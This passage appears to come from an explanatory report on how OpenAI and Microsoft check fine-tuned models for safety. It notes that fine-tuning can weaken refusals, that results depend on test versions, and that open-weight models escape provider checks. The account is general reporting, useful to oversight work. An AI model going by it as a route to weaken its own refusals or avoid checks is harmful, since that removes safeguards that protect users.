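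The companies' checks provide little evidence of how often fine-tuning weakens refusals. Microsoft keeps only the verdict on whether a model is fit for deployment, and neither guide gives the limits or the number of test prompts. One customer's report suggests that a pass or a failure can also depend on the version of the test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the customer wrote that a dataset about planning data analysis had passed earlier but now failed with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem.

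OpenAI is closing this service and no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft extended its GPT-4o fine-tuning service until at least the end of September 2026 and plans to keep the resulting models running until March 31, 2027. Customers who switch to open-weight models on their own computers will have no provider to check the result.
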